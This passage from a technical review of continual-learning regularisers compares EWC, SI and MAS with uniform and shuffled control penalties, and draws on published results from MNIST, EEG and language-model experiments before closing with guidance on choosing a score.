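3. Change one group at a time by random amounts with random signs and a typical size $s$. Record how much the loss on the held-back data rises, and repeat with several draws and several sizes.
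4. Compare the average rise with the prediction, which is $s^2$ times the sum of the group's scores.
5. Train a copy of the network on task B without a penalty. Apply each group's real changes to the task A network and compare again, this time with the sum of importance times squared change.

Only the relative sizes of the scores matter, since the penalty strength absorbs any common factor. When damage is plotted against score on logarithmic axes, the points should lie on a line of slope 1. A score that follows the square root of the curvature, as SI and MAS roughly do, should give a slope of about 2, because the damage grows with the square of the score.

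Step 5 is necessary because averaging over random signs cancels the interactions between weights. In the network $y=(a+b)x$, changing $a$ and $b$ with the same sign causes damage of 2, and changing them with opposite signs causes none. The average is 1, which equals the penalty, so the score would pass step 4 perfectly. Training on task B moves the weights in one particular direction, so the error no longer averages out. If a score does well in step 4 and badly in step 5, estimating the same score more accurately won't fix the problem.

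A score that predicts damage may still add little to the final accuracy. This can be tested by repeating the complete training sequence with two control penalties. The first gives every weight the same importance. The second shuffles the real scores at random among the weights of each layer, which preserves each layer's total and the spread of its scores. If the real scores give higher accuracy than the uniform penalty but not higher than the shuffled one, the benefit comes from leaving many weights free, regardless of which ones. A third control that shuffles the scores across the whole network would show whether the real scores only distinguish between layers.

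Benzing tested a control that used the size of each weight after training as its importance. On permuted MNIST, this control stayed below 95 per cent accuracy, while EWC, SI and MAS all exceeded 97 per cent.

Every version, controls included, needs its own search for the penalty strength. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, trained networks on 78 two-class tasks from five image datasets, with the task named at test time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the end, for the best and worst strengths in their comparison:

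| | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no penalty | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| SI, worst strength | 66.3 | 51.9 |
| SI, best strength | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Online EWC, worst strength | 61.1 | 54.6 |
| Online EWC, best strength | 82.1 | 79.6 |
| Adagrad, no penalty | 77.9 | 73.5 |

SI and online EWC were less than 2 points apart when each used its best penalty strength. Within each method, the best and worst strengths were 14 to 26 points apart, and in the convolutional network a badly chosen strength did worse than no penalty.

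Adagrad, in the last row, is a useful baseline. This optimiser divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Hsu and colleagues suggest that it forgets less because weights that earlier tasks used heavily take smaller steps. It needs no anchor, task boundaries or penalty strength. But its steps shrink for every weight that keeps receiving gradients, so some of its success may come from slower learning in general.

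A single average also conceals how a method reached it. Ehret and colleagues therefore report accuracy on each task right after the network learned it as well as accuracy at the end. In one of their tests, a recurrent network learned ten tasks of ten sound classes each, taken from the AudioSet collection:

| | Just after learning (%) | After all ten tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.0 | 49.0 |
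| Online EWC | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| SI | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| Hypernetwork | 73.1 | 71.8 |

SI lost less than a point between the two measurements and online EWC lost 3.3, but SI initially learned each task slightly less well. The hypernetwork, a second network that generates a different set of weights for each task, avoided most of this trade-off. Its advantage grew on harder tasks. In classifying sequences of handwritten digits, all three methods exceeded 97 per cent accuracy with one digit per sequence. With four digits, online EWC reached 73 per cent, SI 70 and the hypernetwork 94.

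### The dispute over uniform penalties

Researchers have disagreed about whether the scores beat a uniform penalty, which gives every weight equal importance. According to Benzing, Hsu and colleagues found EWC, SI and MAS worse than a uniform penalty, but the results Hsu and colleagues report are more mixed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten runs. "Stored images" means mixing a small sample of old images into later training.

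| | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Permuted MNIST, task-incremental | Permuted MNIST, domain-incremental | Permuted MNIST, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no penalty | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 | 93.4 | 74.1 | 14.0 |
| Uniform penalty | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 | 95.5 | 91.1 | 13.9 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 | 95.4 | 91.0 | 26.3 |
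| SI | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 58.5 |
| MAS | 99.2 | 68.6 | 19.5 | 96.7 | 94.1 | 50.8 |
| Stored images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 |

On Split MNIST, the uniform penalty beat EWC in all three settings, beat SI in two and beat MAS in one. On permuted MNIST, SI and MAS beat the uniform penalty in every setting, and EWC roughly tied with it except in the class-incremental one.

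EWC may have done poorly on Split MNIST partly because its penalty was too weak. With the much larger strength that van de Ven and Tolias used, EWC closed most of the gap between it and the uniform penalty.

Benzing reran the uniform penalty on domain-incremental permuted MNIST. One version kept the importance constant, and another increased it in proportion to the number of tasks, as happens when scores add up. The increasing version did better but reached only 88 per cent, compared with about 97 for the three scores. Benzing didn't repeat the test on CIFAR.

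The two groups used quite different settings:

| Permuted MNIST, domain-incremental | Hsu and colleagues | Benzing |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each of two hidden layers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Adam's learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Epochs per task | 10 | 20 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Pixel values | mean 0, variance 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| Adam's averages between tasks | kept | reset |
| Uniform penalty (%) | 91.1 | 88 |
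| EWC (%) | 91.0 | 97.1 |
| SI (%) | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| MAS (%) | 94.1 | 97.3 |

The uniform penalty did about as well in both setups, while the importance scores did 3 to 6 points better with Benzing's settings. The learning rate is a likely reason. Both groups trained for about 4,700 steps per task, and Adam's steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, so the weights in Hsu and colleagues' networks could move only about a tenth as far. Smaller movements limit forgetting on their own, which leaves less room for a good importance score to help. Benzing didn't test which of these differences in setup widens the gap between the importance scores and the uniform penalty.

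On balance, the importance scores contain useful information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues and, later, Li and colleagues also found that a uniform penalty worked worse than one weighted by the Fisher information. Split MNIST is a poor benchmark for testing this, because the uniform penalty comes within about a point of MAS when the model is told which task it is doing.

### Results in the three test settings

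When the network is told which task it is being tested on, a penalty lets it perform almost as well as if it had trained on all the data. In the domain-incremental setting, the result depends on the benchmark: penalties score only a few points below methods that store images on Permuted MNIST, but almost 30 points below them on Split MNIST.

The penalties failed on class-incremental Split MNIST, and van de Ven and Tolias concluded that this setting seems to require replay, which is training on old examples or generated substitutes. Logits reversal has since raised class-incremental accuracy on larger image sets, though it often remains well below 50 per cent.

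Saving memory is not a reason to prefer a penalty here. Hsu and colleagues gave the stored images the same amount of memory that online EWC and SI use for their importances and anchors. On Split MNIST, that memory holds about 1,100 images at 32 bits per pixel, which gave 90.8 per cent accuracy in the class-incremental setting, or about 4,400 images at 8 bits per pixel, which gave 95.6 per cent. Privacy rules or missing data can still rule out stored images.

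Class-incremental results also depend on a detail that papers easily omit. Hsu and colleagues normally added an output for each class when it first appeared. They then repeated the test with outputs for all classes in place from the start. On permuted MNIST, where ten digits in ten permutations make 100 classes, accuracy in per cent changed as follows:

| | Outputs added as classes appear | All outputs present from the start |
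|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | 13.9 | 43.2 |
| EWC | 26.3 | 92.0 |
| Online EWC | 42.6 | 86.6 |
| SI | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| MAS | 50.8 | 73.8 |

EWC went from the worst of the four scores to the best. On Split MNIST the change made almost no difference, and every penalty still scored near 20 per cent. This is probably because differently shuffled images look nothing alike, so a network can tell which task an image belongs to, whereas a 3 and an 8 are the same kind of picture.

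### Noisy recordings from different people

Most of these benchmarks contain clean images with reliable labels. Peire and colleagues instead used EEG recordings taken while people watched film clips. These recordings are noisy and vary a great deal from person to person. The DREAMER dataset has 23 people, 14 recording channels and four emotion classes, while SEED has 15 people, 62 channels and three classes. Peire and colleagues held back a fifth of the people to test how well the network worked on people it had not been trained on.

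The table shows averages over random seeds, multiplied by 100. "Change" is the average change in accuracy on earlier people since the network learned them.

| | DREAMER: final accuracy | DREAMER: change | DREAMER: F1 on new people | SEED: final accuracy | SEED: change | SEED: F1 on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.7 | −51.9 | 22.3 | 52.4 | −29.9 | 45.8 |
| EWC | 34.9 | −24.4 | 24.6 | 52.2 | −14.3 | 44.2 |
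| SI | 33.7 | −30.8 | 23.1 | 50.9 | −19.3 | 42.6 |
| MAS | 33.2 | −39.7 | 23.0 | 50.1 | −20.9 | 42.2 |

EWC halved forgetting on both datasets, but final accuracy on SEED did not rise because the network also learned less in the first place. Judging from the two columns together, accuracy on each person just after training on DREAMER was roughly 80 per cent without EWC and a little under 60 with it. On SEED, the figures were about 80 and 65. A network that learns less has less to forget, as Peire and colleagues point out, so a smaller loss on old tasks does not prove better protection.

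No method significantly improved accuracy on people the network had not yet trained on. Peire and colleagues see this as a fundamental mismatch between the methods and the problem. Gradients from successive people often pointed in opposing directions, so preserving the solution for one person could interfere with learning the next. This is a good reason for caution when building a model for new users. But EWC, SI and MAS were designed to preserve old skills, and a test with only a few seeds could easily miss a modest gain.

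Their data don't support their further argument that the penalties make the outcome sensitive to the order of the people. For one held-back person in DREAMER, F1 ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 across five orders with no penalty, and from 0.16 to 0.28 with EWC. The study does show that the penalties prevented too much new learning on these data. But it didn't compare them with a uniform or shuffled penalty, so it doesn't show whether the scores picked the wrong weights.

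### One hundred tasks in a language model

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* tests SI and online EWC on a much larger network and a much longer sequence of tasks. Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, learned 100 sets of questions and answers in turn through LoRA adapters. Each set had 50 or 100 questions. The test repeated the training questions without naming the set, so it measured memory rather than generalisation.

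There were three datasets. Symbol-QA pairs random strings, LLM-QA contains facts about invented things, and Real-QA contains real questions that the model had failed to answer in five attempts. "Replay" here means practising on text that the previous version of the model generated. "Merging" means adding each finished adapter to the model's main weights and starting a new one. The table gives the percentage of all answers that the model still got right at the end, averaged over three seeds:

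| | Symbol-QA | LLM-QA | Real-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Online EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| SI | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Replay and merging | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| Replay, merging and SI | 15.7 | 41.2 | 54.8 |

On their own, the importance penalties did little to prevent forgetting. Online EWC also interfered with learning. Right after training on each set, the model answered 86 per cent of Symbol-QA and 89 per cent of LLM-QA questions correctly, compared with 97 and 96 per cent without protection.

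These results are weaker evidence against the scores than they look, because the researchers fixed the penalty strengths at 1 for SI and 1,000 for online EWC without searching for better values. They did not test MAS. SI's damping term was 0.1, which is large for this setup. With 130 training steps per set and a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight in the first two datasets could move by at most about 0.065, a squared displacement of about 0.004. The damping term therefore made up nearly all of the denominator.

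SI was more useful in combination with other methods. Averaged over all combinations of the other methods, adding SI raised retention by 5.8 points on LLM-QA and 6.3 on Real-QA, with no detectable effect on Symbol-QA. The gains are puzzling when merging is involved, because each new adapter starts from fresh values and, as with O-LoRA, the old importances no longer correspond to the weights they were computed for. The penalty might help just by limiting how far the adapter moves. A shuffled or uniform penalty would also do that, but the experiment included neither.

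Even the best combinations only slowed the forgetting. Accuracy fell by half after 19, 32 and 44 later sets on the three datasets, compared with one or two without protection. The model's average score on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge also fell, from 69 per cent before training to about 13 per cent after training on LLM-QA or Real-QA with replay, merging and SI. The importance scores started from zero at the first set, so they didn't record which weights mattered for the skills the model already had.

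### Which score to use

EWC, SI and MAS usually perform similarly in Benzing's tests when their regularization strengths are well chosen, so practical constraints are a better guide for choosing between them than small benchmark differences. SOS in the table is Benzing's variant of SI.

| Situation | Score to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, output is class probabilities | MAS or the exact Fisher | Neither uses the dataset's labels |
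| No labels, output is an embedding | MAS | The Fisher needs a probability model |
| Many wrong labels | MAS or the exact Fisher | Mislabelled examples can dominate the empirical Fisher |
| Pretrained network whose weights barely move | MAS or the exact Fisher | SI's damping term hides weights that were good from the start |
| Small batches, boundaries known, no time for an extra pass | SOS, or SI | Both reuse gradients from training |
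| Batches of about 2,000 or more | SOS with its two-batch correction, or a score computed after training | SI lost up to 4 points with large batches |
| Time for a short pass after each task | Exact Fisher on about 500 examples, or MAS | Both gave good results from small samples |
| Unknown task boundaries | MAS updated when the loss levels off | The other standard versions need to know when a task ends |
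| All classes must be told apart, old data available | Stored examples first, with a penalty as an addition | Penalties alone have a poor record in this setting |

When two rows apply, the one about missing information should decide. For example, MAS is the choice for a pretrained network with no labels and no known boundaries, even if time is short, because a faster score would lack the information it needs. If the exact Fisher is nearly zero after training, a much larger penalty strength is the first thing to try, and MAS on logits is the natural alternative.
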